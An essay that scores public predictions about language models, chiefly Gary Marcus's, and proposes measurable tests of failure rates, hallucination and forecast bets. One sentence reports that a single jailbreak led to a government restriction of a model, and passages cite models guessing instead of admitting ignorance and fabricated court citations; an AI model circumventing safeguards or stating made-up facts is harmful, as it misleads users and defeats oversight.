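In July 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5, Marcus published seven predictions about it in the essay *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-5*. At the end, he revealed that he had taken nearly all of the text from his 2022 essay on GPT-4, replacing "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and trimming a few lines. The lines he cut included those about medical advice.

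The reissue was a joke meant to show that the problems of 2022 were still there. It would not have worked if OpenAI had eliminated hallucinations in the meantime. But because the same text fits two models released more than two years apart, we can't use it to find out how they differ.

After the release, Marcus wrote in *GPT-5* that he would have been impressed by a system that went a week without people finding "boatloads of ridiculous errors". He deserves credit for naming an outcome that would have changed his mind, but hardly any model could have achieved it. ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. If it made a ridiculous error only once in a million prompts, users would still see about 2,500 a day and post the funny ones.

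His own hour of testing GPT-5 is better evidence because he reported successes as well as failures. The model got several of his first questions right but did badly when he turned to images. He also admitted that he had wrongly predicted OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something truly remarkable.

How disappointing GPT-5 was depends on the comparison. Marcus compared it with Grok 4, which had come out a month earlier, and found it barely better. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* also calls it an incremental improvement over OpenAI's other recent models, but a very large improvement over the original GPT-4. Since Marcus had reused his GPT-4 predictions, the comparison with GPT-4 seems more relevant.

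Marcus's prediction about connecting models to other programs turned out to be the least accurate. In *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, the programmer Willison (2026) recalls that coding agents, which work by passing a model's output to other software, went from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for everyday use in November 2025. He attributes the change to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Neither is GPT-5, so the prediction may still have been true of the model Marcus named, but it no longer described the technology well about four months after he reissued it.

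### A day with GPT-4 and an hour with GPT-4o

In June 2022, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus offered to bet Scott Alexander that he and Ernest Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. The offer assumed that GPT-4 would have basically the same design as GPT-3, with more data. The terms were negotiable.

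Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, declined the bet because he too expected Marcus and Davis to find many problems. He described it as a bet that GPT-4 would be perfect, which isn't quite right, since Marcus would have needed many failures to win, not just one. Alexander and Marcus might have found something to disagree about if they had bet on a specific number, for example on whether Marcus and Davis would need more than 200 attempts to find 50 failures.

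Alexander made his own forecasts instead. He gave a 66% chance that before 2030 someone would produce a language model that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, and suggested beating a 10-year-old as the test. This test had a human baseline, which Marcus's offer lacked. Alexander had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3. He also gave a 97% chance of a model significantly better than those of 2022 "by Gary Marcus' admission". That forecast has surely come true, given what Marcus wrote about GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.

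In July 2025, after Alexander announced that he had won a bet with someone else about image composition, Marcus proposed another bet. Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won, but denied that image generators had mastered compositionality, roughly the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. A model that could draw this scene half the time would have only a 6% chance of failing four straight times, so GPT-4o's success rate on this prompt was probably below half.

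Marcus wrote that he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour, and predicted that failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of inherent limits of language models. This is the best of his persistence claims because it has a date, a subject and a baseline of under ten minutes per failure, but it doesn't define "easy". The natural definition would be that someone with Marcus's experience, given an hour with the best image generator available, can still find six errors that are obvious to a teenager. Both sides would also need to agree on which system they are testing, because some people blamed GPT-5's bad pictures on a separate, older image model.

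### Seven out of seven, or three and a quarter

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven short predictions for that year. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he judged all seven to be "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's model o3, which the company had announced in December but not yet released. He asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka compared each prediction with its opposite, asking which better described what had happened, and then scored the prediction between 0 and 1.

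| Prediction for 2024 | Its opposite | Habryka's score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | Fewer than 7 or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies rarely have to cut prices to compete | 1 |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage over rivals) for anyone | A leading company is secure against competition | 0.8 |
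| No robust solution to hallucinations | A robust solution | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Almost no adoption, or some of the fastest in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | Very low or very high profits, or a very different number of winners | 0.1 |

The total is 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought one could reasonably argue for 4, and for 5 at a stretch.

They disagreed most sharply about the second prediction. Habryka counted o1 and o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, as the biggest advance in years. Marcus replied that he had explicitly named GPT-5 as the yardstick, that practically everyone had expected it soon, and that it had not arrived. Both readings are defensible. But as another participant pointed out, Marcus's reading makes the outcome depend on OpenAI's branding, since the company could have made the prediction false by naming o3 "GPT-5".

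Marcus has the better case on profits, because Habryka included the chipmaker Nvidia and Marcus was plainly writing about companies that build models. On adoption, Habryka relied on how many companies were trying to use AI, but Marcus had predicted how much of that use would last, which was too early to judge. Marcus was wrong about the number of models, because Habryka counted more than 20, though he would have been right if he had said "at least 7". Marcus complained that people had been surprised at the time that he expected so many.

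Inverting a prediction is a good way to test whether it has content, but the result depends on how the judge words the opposite. Inversion also doesn't help with predictions that a failure will persist. The opposite of "no robust solution to hallucinations" is a robust solution, which nobody had, so Marcus gets a full point for something almost everyone expected. The discussion produced one example of what a clearer forecast might look like: no system released in 2024 would, because of larger-scale training on text, improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Its author thought this would have been fairly clearly correct, and also fairly uncontroversial.

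Most of the seven predictions concern business. Only two, about a massive advance and about hallucinations, bear much on what language models can do, and Habryka gave Marcus one point out of two for those.

### The lists for 2025 and 2026

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence, without giving probabilities. The 17 high-confidence predictions included that there would be no AGI that year, that unreliability, hallucinations and "reasoning flubs" would each persist in generative AI, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. The AGI forecast was worth making because Elon Musk had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. One reader parodied the list by rewriting it as an enthusiast might, with AGI possibly arriving as soon as 2026 and a single system solving up to four of the tasks in Marcus's bet with the policy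 researcher Miles Brundage.

One of the medium-confidence predictions was that 2025 "could well be" the year the valuations of big AI companies started to fall. It wasn't, and Marcus (2026) acknowledged in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

He had little confidence in the last two predictions. One was that generative AI might play an important part in a large-scale cyberattack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organizations. The other was that there might be no "GPT-5 level" model in 2025, which he now defined as a model that community consensus judged to be a huge leap in all areas. Because this definition didn't depend on a model's name, the forecast could still be judged after OpenAI released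 a model called GPT-5. Many people found that model disappointing, and the forecast arguably came true.

In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct. Nobody else appears to have published a score for that list. If "high confidence" meant about 95%, his score of 94% closely matches it, so he may be very good at judging which of his beliefs are safe. But a forecaster can get the same score by making easy predictions, such as the one on his list that copyright lawsuits would continue.

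The 2026 list is shorter and riskier, and Marcus predicted that he would do worse on it. He expected no AGI in 2026 or 2027, household robots that were "all demo and very little product", more work on world models and hybrid systems, and a growing backlash against AI that would make it an issue in the US midterm elections. He also wrote that 2025 would be known as the year of the peak bubble. That looks doubtful by his own figures. In November 2026 he thought Anthropic would be lucky to go public at $1.5 trillion, which was still several times its value at the end of 2025. He had added, though, that valuations might rise before they fell. This list also seems to have no independent score, and the year isn't over.

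### Why persistence can matter

None of this makes persistence claims unimportant. The best argument for them is that people can only hand a job over to a system if it is reliable enough, and an impressive average doesn't settle that. Suppose an agent has to take 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently. It completes the whole job without a mistake with probability

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

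In practice, agents can notice and correct some of their errors, so the true figure may be higher, but someone still has to check the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that top its index of AI capabilities.

Sometimes a single failure is enough to cause harm. A lawyer who files one invented precedent can face sanctions, however many real ones are in the brief. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. The increase fits Marcus's prediction that the risks from hallucination would escalate, but it doesn't show that models were hallucinating more often, because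 the number of cases also rises when more lawyers use them. Attackers, too, need only one prompt that works. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) attributes the US government's restriction of Claude Fable 5, three days after its release, to a single jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards.

Marcus also thinks the failures persist because they share a cause. Since 1998 he has argued that neural networks do badly on inputs unlike their training data, a problem called distribution shift. In August 2025 he wrote that a study from Arizona State University had shown this to be true "even in the latest, greatest models". But the researchers had trained small models from scratch on letter-shifting puzzles. Such experiments can isolate a cause because the researchers know exactly what was in the training data, but the results may not hold for a model thousands of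 times larger. If they do hold, failures should be concentrated on unfamiliar problems and stay about as frequent there as models grow, which can be checked only by measuring failure rates.

### How to measure persistence

When OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the company had not disclosed how often its system failed. It is also fair to ask how often his own forecasts have failed.

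In the prediction market *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve*, traders bet on whether at least one such task would still be beyond every leading language model at the end of 2026. People must be able to learn the task in under 15 minutes and do it with pen and paper, and the models may not run code or search the web. Traders put the chance at 64% in September 2025. The rules are detailed but don't specify a failure rate. A single task is enough for "yes", while "no" requires it to become clear that some model can do anything most people can do, which is close to impossible to demonstrate.

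The simplest measure is the number of failures per hundred fresh prompts. Someone who has not seen the model's answers would write the prompts after its training ended and publish all the results. Marcus and Davis came close to this in 2020, when they tried about 150 examples on GPT-3 and posted them all. A hundred prompts give only a rough estimate. If a model fails none of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would pass all hundred about 5% of the time. But a hundred prompts are enough to distinguish a model that fails one time in three from one that rarely fails, which none of the lists can do.

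For hallucinations, such measurements exist, though the headline numbers are easy to misread. The benchmark AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. As arrowtsx.dev explains, its hallucination rate is the share of questions the model couldn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. If a model answers a share $a$ of all questions correctly and has a hallucination rate $h$, the number of wrong answers per hundred questions is

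$$100\,(1-a)\,h$$

In June 2026, arrowtsx.dev listed rates from 28% for the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with Claude Fable 5 at 48% and GPT-5.5 at 86%. In November, Voss reported 4.2% for Google's then unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. If the definition of the rate is unchanged, Gemini 4 Carbon gave at most 2.3 wrong answers per hundred questions. A model that got 45% right and had GPT-5.5's rate would give about 47.

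This rate has fallen a long way, at least for the best model. The comparison is imperfect, because the November figure comes from version 1.1 of the benchmark and the June figures may not. Progress has also been uneven. GPT-5.5 was a leading model in June and still guessed most of the time when it didn't know the answer. A model can also lower its rate without knowing more, by saying "I don't know" more often, which makes it more trustworthy but no better at reasoning. In September 2026, in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus still listed "not make stuff up" among the things machines struggle with. To make that claim testable, he would have to decide in advance whether 2 wrong answers in a hundred hard questions counts as struggling.

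A second measure is how long it takes to find a failure. If each attempt takes $t$ minutes to write and check, and a share $q$ of attempts expose a failure, the average search takes $t/q$ minutes. At two minutes an attempt, Marcus's pace of under ten minutes per failure in July 2025 implies that more than a fifth of his prompts exposed one. If the same search took 100 minutes in 2027, the share would have dropped to 2%. This measure suits Marcus's method because he looks for weak points rather than sampling ordinary use. For the same reason, the result depends on the searcher, who may also get better with practice. A fair comparison would give the same people the old and new models on the same day.

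Marcus himself suggested the third measure, in his 2022 reply to Alexander. He wrote that it might take three paragraphs to break GPT-4 where one had been enough for GPT-3, and that he would still not regard GPT-4 as having a theory of the world. He treated this as a minor concession, but length is a sensitive measure of reliability. If a model gets each step of a problem right with probability $s$, independently, it has an even chance of solving problems with

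$$k = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln s}$$

steps. That is about 69 steps when $s$ is 0.99 and about 693 when $s$ is 0.999, so a change that is barely noticeable on short problems makes a tenfold difference on long ones.

The evaluation group METR measures something similar for software tasks, using the time a skilled person needs instead of the number of steps. By its 2025 estimates, GPT-4 could succeed half the time on tasks that take such a person about five minutes, and GPT-5 on tasks that take a little over two hours. Those tasks are tidier than most real work, and they don't test whether a model can draw a bicycle without wheels. Still, the estimates differ roughly 25-fold between two models for which Marcus had made almost exactly the same predictions.

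## Claims too vague or too mobile to score

Counting a model's failures can show its error rate, but some claims are not about error rates. In June 2022 Alexander reported that a newer version of GPT-3 correctly answered four of six prompts that the original had failed. Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but wrote that there had been "zero qualitative change".

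### Comprehension

Marcus meant that GPT-3 still had no model of the world and was only parroting more text. That claim is compatible with any rise in accuracy, because he could always attribute the rise to the extra text. He had made a similar argument that March in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), published in the magazine Nautilus. He pointed out that scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is not "genuine comprehension". He was right about what the laws measure, but he didn't propose a measure of comprehension. When he graded the essay in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he marked this claim "still true" without citing a test.

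Claims about what goes on inside a model can be tested. The search for a game board inside the Othello network and the test that blocked streets in Manhattan could each have had either result. Marcus came close to a test of comprehension with a challenge he set in 2014. He told Hoffmann in *'Not on the Best Path'* that a system should be able to watch a film outside its training data and say why a character did something or why a line is funny, as reliably as the average person. Both sides could score that if someone fixed the number of films, the questions and the graders.

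Another test Marcus offered has conditions that conflict. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had asked for tasks that GPT-10 would do badly at if nobody added new ideas. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 could watch whole movies and answer subtle questions about them. But GPT-10 had to be a larger GPT-3 with "no extra bells and whistles". GPT-3 could read only text, so a model that could watch movies would not meet that condition.

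### From the example to the general problem

In April 2022, after OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2, Marcus tweeted that "Compositionality *is* the wall". His evidence was that DALL-E 2 could not reliably draw even a red cube and a blue cube. By July 2025, Marcus agreed that GPT-4o could draw a nightclub scene in which a scientist balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. But he quoted his own 2022 remark that the real question was about "the general phenomena", not specific prompts.

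He had good reasons. Old prompts may be in the training data, and different mechanisms can produce the same output, so one picture reveals little about how a system works. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that GPT-4o also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. That weakens the point about training data but not the one about mechanisms.

The second reason applies to failures too, since one bad picture is as little evidence about the mechanism as one good picture. Marcus and Davis had tried only 14 prompts on DALL-E 2, and Marcus fairly described tests on that scale as producing "a pretty good hunch" at best, but the tweet about the wall expressed more confidence than that. A single failure can refute a claim of complete mastery, which Alexander had carelessly made, and a single success can refute the claim that a system can't combine parts at all. To test a claim between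 those extremes, someone has to specify how many prompts to use, and how hard they should be, before seeing the pictures.

### What counts as a language model

In 2022, Marcus claimed that language models are inherently weak at understanding the world "unless hybridized with symbolic systems". He has since applied that exception broadly. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he counted o3 as a hybrid whenever it runs Python code. He thought even GPT-4 "probably wasn't" a pure language model, because he suspected its safeguards included symbolic filters. In April 2026, he called Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code the biggest advance since the language model and a "massive vindication for me personally". His evidence, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, was leaked source code containing a 3,167-line component full of if-then rules.

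Marcus deserves credit for getting part of this right, since language models do work better with code and other tools. He has argued for hybrids since at least 2001, and in 2022 he gave an 80% chance that AI would need symbol manipulation, against Alexander's 34%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, disagreed, and in 2018 he compared hybrids to adding electricity to a gasoline engine when one could just build an electric car. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, quoted in Scientific American, still thinks adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

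But he also uses the exemption to avoid counterevidence. In 2023 he treated GPT-4's errors as evidence about language models, but if GPT-4 was a hybrid, those were a hybrid's errors. He holds that being a hybrid is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, so only the success of a system without symbolic parts could count against his thesis. A hybrid's failure is consistent with the thesis, and its success would support it.

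A counterexample to skeptics' claims about standard language models seems to have come in July 2025, when an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quoted an OpenAI researcher who described it as a reasoning language model that used no tools or internet. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (Marcus and Davis, 2025) called the score "awfully impressive" but argued from the model's scratchy, muttering prose that it was "not simply a standard LLM, whatever it is". That may be right, since OpenAI disclosed little about how the model worked. But an odd writing style isn't evidence of a symbolic component, and if any unusual training makes a model nonstandard, no future success can count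 against the skeptics' claims.

The word "neurosymbolic" also makes predictions hard to score. When Alexander proposed a bet in 2022 about "deep learning based" models, Marcus objected that the phrase might not exclude anything serious, and the same objection can be made to "neurosymbolic". Belle and Marcus (2026) acknowledge in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that the approach is a "broad church". In *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (2025), Marcus counted DeepSeek R1 as a partial example because its developers used fixed rules to check answers during training. Almost all commercial software also contains long chains of if-then rules, including the software that connects any chatbot to its users.

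Marcus also made a claim about causes, which is easier to test. He wrote that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic and not because of scaling. Let $S(m,h)$ be the share of tasks that a model $m$ completes when software $h$ surrounds it. The improvement from an old system to a new one then has two parts:

$$S(m_1,h_1)-S(m_0,h_0)=\big[S(m_1,h_0)-S(m_0,h_0)\big]+\big[S(m_1,h_1)-S(m_1,h_0)\big]$$

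The first bracket is the gain from putting the new model in the old software, and the second is the further gain from the new software. If Marcus is right, the second should be much larger. (The split can depend on which part one replaces first, so a careful tester would try both orders.)

The evidence so far suggests the opposite. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, but Willison says coding agents became dependable only that November, and he credits new models. Marcus's favorite graph, which shows Grok 4's scores on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, also supports him less than he thinks. Grok 4 scored about 25% without tools and 39% with them, so tools clearly helped. But the best score in the benchmark's original paper, six months earlier, was 8%, also without tools. That 8% somewhat understates the older models' ability, because the exam's makers had removed questions that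 models of the time could answer.

### The wall

The title "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" gives no date or threshold. The essay is slightly more specific. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and that larger models had begun to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Without the "may", the passage would imply that the next model would improve little in those four areas.

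On that reading, GPT-4's results were mixed. According to OpenAI's technical report, it scored 95% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, compared with 86% for GPT-3.5. On a test of truthfulness, it was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before OpenAI tuned it on people's ratings, and much better afterward. Marcus was criticizing scaling alone, so the small gain before tuning supports him.

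Marcus has since explained the wall in several other ways. In June 2022 he said it was whatever wasn't improving with scale in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. In early 2025 he wrote that he had published the essay "too soon", and that he had been agnostic about how many more leaps there would be. He called one more giant leap after 2022, and then no more, "broadly consistent" with his warnings. In late 2025, *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* argued against the idea that scaling would get all the way to AGI. Marcus (2026) posted in May that the essay had never been about AI's potential upper limits, and that its substance was "100% correct".

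These readings have very different chances of being wrong. Models will always fail to improve on some test, so the BIG-Bench version is nearly certain to hold. The version about AGI has support in the 2022 text, where Marcus doubted that scaling would be enough and called for hybrids. But only reaching AGI by scaling a pure language model would refute it, and it seems unlikely that anyone will try, because the leading developers now also train models to reason and use tools.

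Marcus's critics made his title easier to defend by attacking a claim he hadn't made. According to Fortune (2025), LeCun joked in response that cars with AI driving assistance weren't hitting walls either. That would answer a prediction of no further progress of any kind, which Marcus hadn't made, though his title invited the misunderstanding. In 2024 he said he would soften the title slightly.

### A refusal to forecast

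Declining to make precise predictions can be defensible. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *gpt-4 prediction* (late 2022), declined to give any numbers for what GPT-4 would do. Some abilities improve smoothly as models grow, while others stay at zero and then suddenly appear. Whether a model "can" do a task may depend on the wording of the prompt. The order in which abilities appear is also strange, since GPT-3 needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator.

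Nostalgebraist considered predicting that GPT-4 wouldn't understand Morse code. No earlier GPT understood it, but nostalgebraist expected one to learn it eventually and had no reason to think it would be a model after GPT-4. Readers would therefore have learned nothing about GPT-4 or the forecaster from whether the prediction came true. If enough people make guesses like this, someone will be right by luck and look wise.

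This objection is good against a single guess but weaker against a long list of guesses with probabilities attached, because luck averages out. A Brier score can then show whether events someone calls 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. We may still learn little from such a list about how language models work if none of the guesses follow from a theory of how they work.

Nostalgebraist thought that language models' value was limited less by scale than by people not knowing how to use them. The post compares OpenAI to a company that sells nuclear fission as a box with thousands of mysterious knobs and leaves customers to find uses for it. Nostalgebraist therefore predicted that GPT-4 would "not be very useful", in effect that for at least a year after its release, businesses would use it for roughly the same kinds of work as GPT-3, in roughly the same amounts. In an addendum, nostalgebraist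 proposed testing this prediction against OpenAI's projection of dramatic revenue growth, since barring a few edge cases, exactly one of the two would come true.

OpenAI exceeded its revenue projection, so nostalgebraist was wrong by the test in the addendum. Reuters reported in December 2022 that the company expected $200 million in revenue in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. By the end of 2023 its sales were running at over $1 billion a year, and in 2024 it took in about $3.7 billion.

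The part about the kinds of work holds up better. Nostalgebraist had described the opposite outcome as a world where GPT-4 wrote publishable novels or did everything a junior programmer does, and that didn't happen within a year. Much of the revenue came from people paying for ChatGPT, which nostalgebraist had partly foreseen, writing that a chat interface would be great for adoption but confusing for companies. But the prediction also covered the amount of use, which grew enormously. Because the forecast came from a theory, its failure is informative, showing that people found uses for language models much faster than the fission comparison suggested.

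### When changing a theory is reasonable

Skeptics should be free to change their minds about what a result means. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell a reasonable revision from an evasion. A revised theory should make new predictions, beyond the result that forced the revision, and some of them should come true.

Astronomy has two examples. When Uranus strayed from its expected path in the 19th century, astronomers kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 an observer found Neptune there. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what the theory predicted, so they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and the discrepancy turned out to be due to an error in Newton's theory.

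Marcus has made one revision that partly passes. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) attributes much of the success to Alpöge's guidance and to Lean, a symbolic proof checker with a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. He adds that he predicted in 2024 that methods with checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. That prediction came before the result and could have turned out false.

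Lakatos also wanted the new prediction to be one that the rival theory would not have made, and the revision does less well on this test. Many proponents expected mathematics and programming to improve fastest, because trial-and-error training is easiest where a computer can check the answer. The prediction therefore doesn't help much in choosing between the two sides. Marcus could have distinguished them by forecasting that models without Lean would make little progress on research mathematics by some date.

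What he and Davis said about the olympiad model is worse, because saying it wasn't a standard language model, "whatever it is", doesn't predict anything. They did make one definite claim about the future in the same essay, when they dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that there would be world-class AI mathematicians within a year. Ten months later, as De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. One result may not make AI a world-class mathematician, but it suggests that the forecast wasn't fantasy.

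De Toffoli and Duede propose their own redefinition of "proof", as something that people can share and understand and that gives them insight. This would exclude the AI proofs. Philosophers had a related worry about proofs too long for anyone to check after a computer helped prove the four-color theorem in 1976. The redefinition may reflect a sensible view of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't address the claim that AI can settle hard mathematical questions.

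### AGI and scaling

Proponents have also changed how they use their terms. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different standard for their contract, a system able to generate $100 billion in profits. Marcus recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted within an hour of DALL-E's release that AGI would be "wild". In August 2025 Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". He may be right, but he had earlier used the term to raise expectations. A forecast of AGI by some year can't be scored if the forecaster may choose the definition afterward.

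The meaning of "scaling" has also broadened. In 2020 it covered only what went into training. In November 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen said several models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then suggested there might be new scaling laws for the computing power a model uses while answering, according to Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*. Some proponents now use the word to mean reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or tool use.

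By Lakatos's test this was a good revision, because it implied that the same model would do better if it used more computing power on each question. A month later, o3 did so on ARC-AGI-1. But a proponent can't also count this success for the 2020 version, which didn't mention training on reasoning, any more than Marcus can count every program with if-then rules as a hybrid. Someone who says in 2026 that scaling works should say which input they mean.

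### Rewriting one claim

Making a vague claim resolvable usually narrows it. In June 2022, Vitor, a reader of Alexander's blog, wrote that image generators failed at tasks requiring "an actual internal world model", and that truly fixing this was as hard as building complete AI. Vitor offered to bet and asked for ideas on how to define the terms. Alexander's terms, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), used five prompts, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts had at least one picture correct in every detail.

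The bet's date, prompts and threshold are clear, but the threshold is low. If a model draws a scene correctly one time in ten, the chance that at least one of ten pictures is right is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. With that success rate on all five prompts, the model would still meet the bet's threshold about three times in four. The bet also had no designated judge, and Alexander soon asked readers to count a robot in a little hat as a farmer.

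A version closer to what Vitor meant might be that, at the end of 2027, no publicly available image generator will draw at least 80 out of 100 new scenes correctly on the first try. Each scene would contain five objects with stated colors and positions. Someone who hadn't seen the model's work would write the scenes after its release, and three graders who didn't know about the bet would decide by majority whether each image was correct. This version leaves out Vitor's claim that a world model is necessary, and a system might pass without one. So before the test, a skeptic who accepts these terms should say how much a loss would lower their confidence in that claim.

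## Public bets that have been settled

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University known for betting on his opinions, had won 24 bets in a row when he bet against language models. In March 2023, within three months of making the bet and almost six years before its deadline, he changed his mind about the models and announced that his reasoning had failed. Formally, he still hasn't lost the bet.

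### Caplan's midterms

In late 2022 Caplan's colleague Alex Tabarrok assured him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan expected it to earn a C-, the grade he gives students who repeat slogans without understanding them. He reports in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* that ChatGPT did worse, scoring 31 out of 100 on his latest labor economics exam. He took this as a sign that enthusiasts were sharing only the best output.

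Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, then challenged Caplan to a bet, and Caplan (2023) published the terms in *AI Bet!* By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. If it earns an A or A- on at least five, Barnett wins $500, and otherwise Caplan does. Barnett paid his stake in advance. Because Caplan grades the exams he is betting on, Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist they both accept, who can throw out an exam and replace it with an older one. If the economist throws out more than four, the bet is cancelled.

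Caplan argued from the base rate for new technologies. He thought that at least 95% of them grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he doubted that AI was an exception. One of his readers objected that someone who follows this rule will be right 95% of the time and miss every technology that matters. The objection is a little unfair, since one can start from a base rate and then revise it. A 95% failure rate means odds of 19 to 1 against a technology, and evidence that is 19 times as likely if the technology delivers as if it doesn't would bring those odds to even.

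A bigger problem is that the base rate applies to a different question, since a technology that disappoints its investors can still pass economics exams. Caplan also bet at roughly even odds, which make sense for anyone who thinks their chance of winning is above 50%, so his bet isn't evidence of anything like 95% confidence.

OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, and a reader named Collin Gray gave it the same exam. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan awarded it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in his class. He wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If an AI has a chance $p$ of an A on each exam, independently, its chance of at least five A's in six is

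$$6p^5(1-p)+p^6$$

An even mix means $p=0.5$, which gives Barnett an 11% chance of winning. After seeing GPT-4's answers, Caplan wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me" and put his own chance at 10 to 15%. That left Barnett with an 85 to 90% chance, which implies that $p$ is about 0.9.

Caplan's January post had included the whole exam with model answers, so GPT-4 might also have trained on it. Friends assured him that it hadn't, but he tested it again on a midterm from a new course that had no earlier exams. Caplan (2023) reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it scored 74 out of 90, the highest score in the class. One question imagined a pandemic policy that saves 800,000 years of life but makes everyone's life 1% worse for a year, and asked how large a population must be before the policy does more harm than good. GPT-4 correctly answered 80 million.

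The exam was new, so GPT-4 could not have memorized the answers. It may well have trained on Caplan's essays, which could have helped with the two of six questions that asked what he had argued, but students are supposed to have read those essays too. Some readers thought the grading was biased, and one complained that GPT-4 lost points on the universal basic income question for disagreeing with Caplan's politics. If so, the bias lowered GPT-4's score, which makes its A more convincing.

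Caplan refused to concede the bet itself because he still had some chance of winning by luck and inflation was shrinking the real value of what he might owe. He doesn't appear to have conceded since, so the bet formally runs until 2029. In February 2025, traders gave him a 7% chance of winning, according to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

GPT-4's answers varied between runs, so luck affected its score. Barnett ran the labor exam himself and gave GPT-4 a 66 in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. One true-or-false question asked whether a selfish person should be keener to stay in school given evidence that credit markets work badly, but not given evidence that education benefits other people. GPT-4 answered "true" in Barnett's run and earned 10 points, but answered "false" in Gray's run and earned 4. With 4 points on that question,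 its total in Barnett's run would have been 60, the lowest possible A.

### Landsburg's exam

The same week that GPT-4 got the top score in Caplan's class, it scored 4 out of 90 on a test by Steven Landsburg, an economist at the University of Rochester. The test, described in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (Landsburg, 2023), used nine questions from recent final exams in his second-year course. The older ChatGPT had scored zero.

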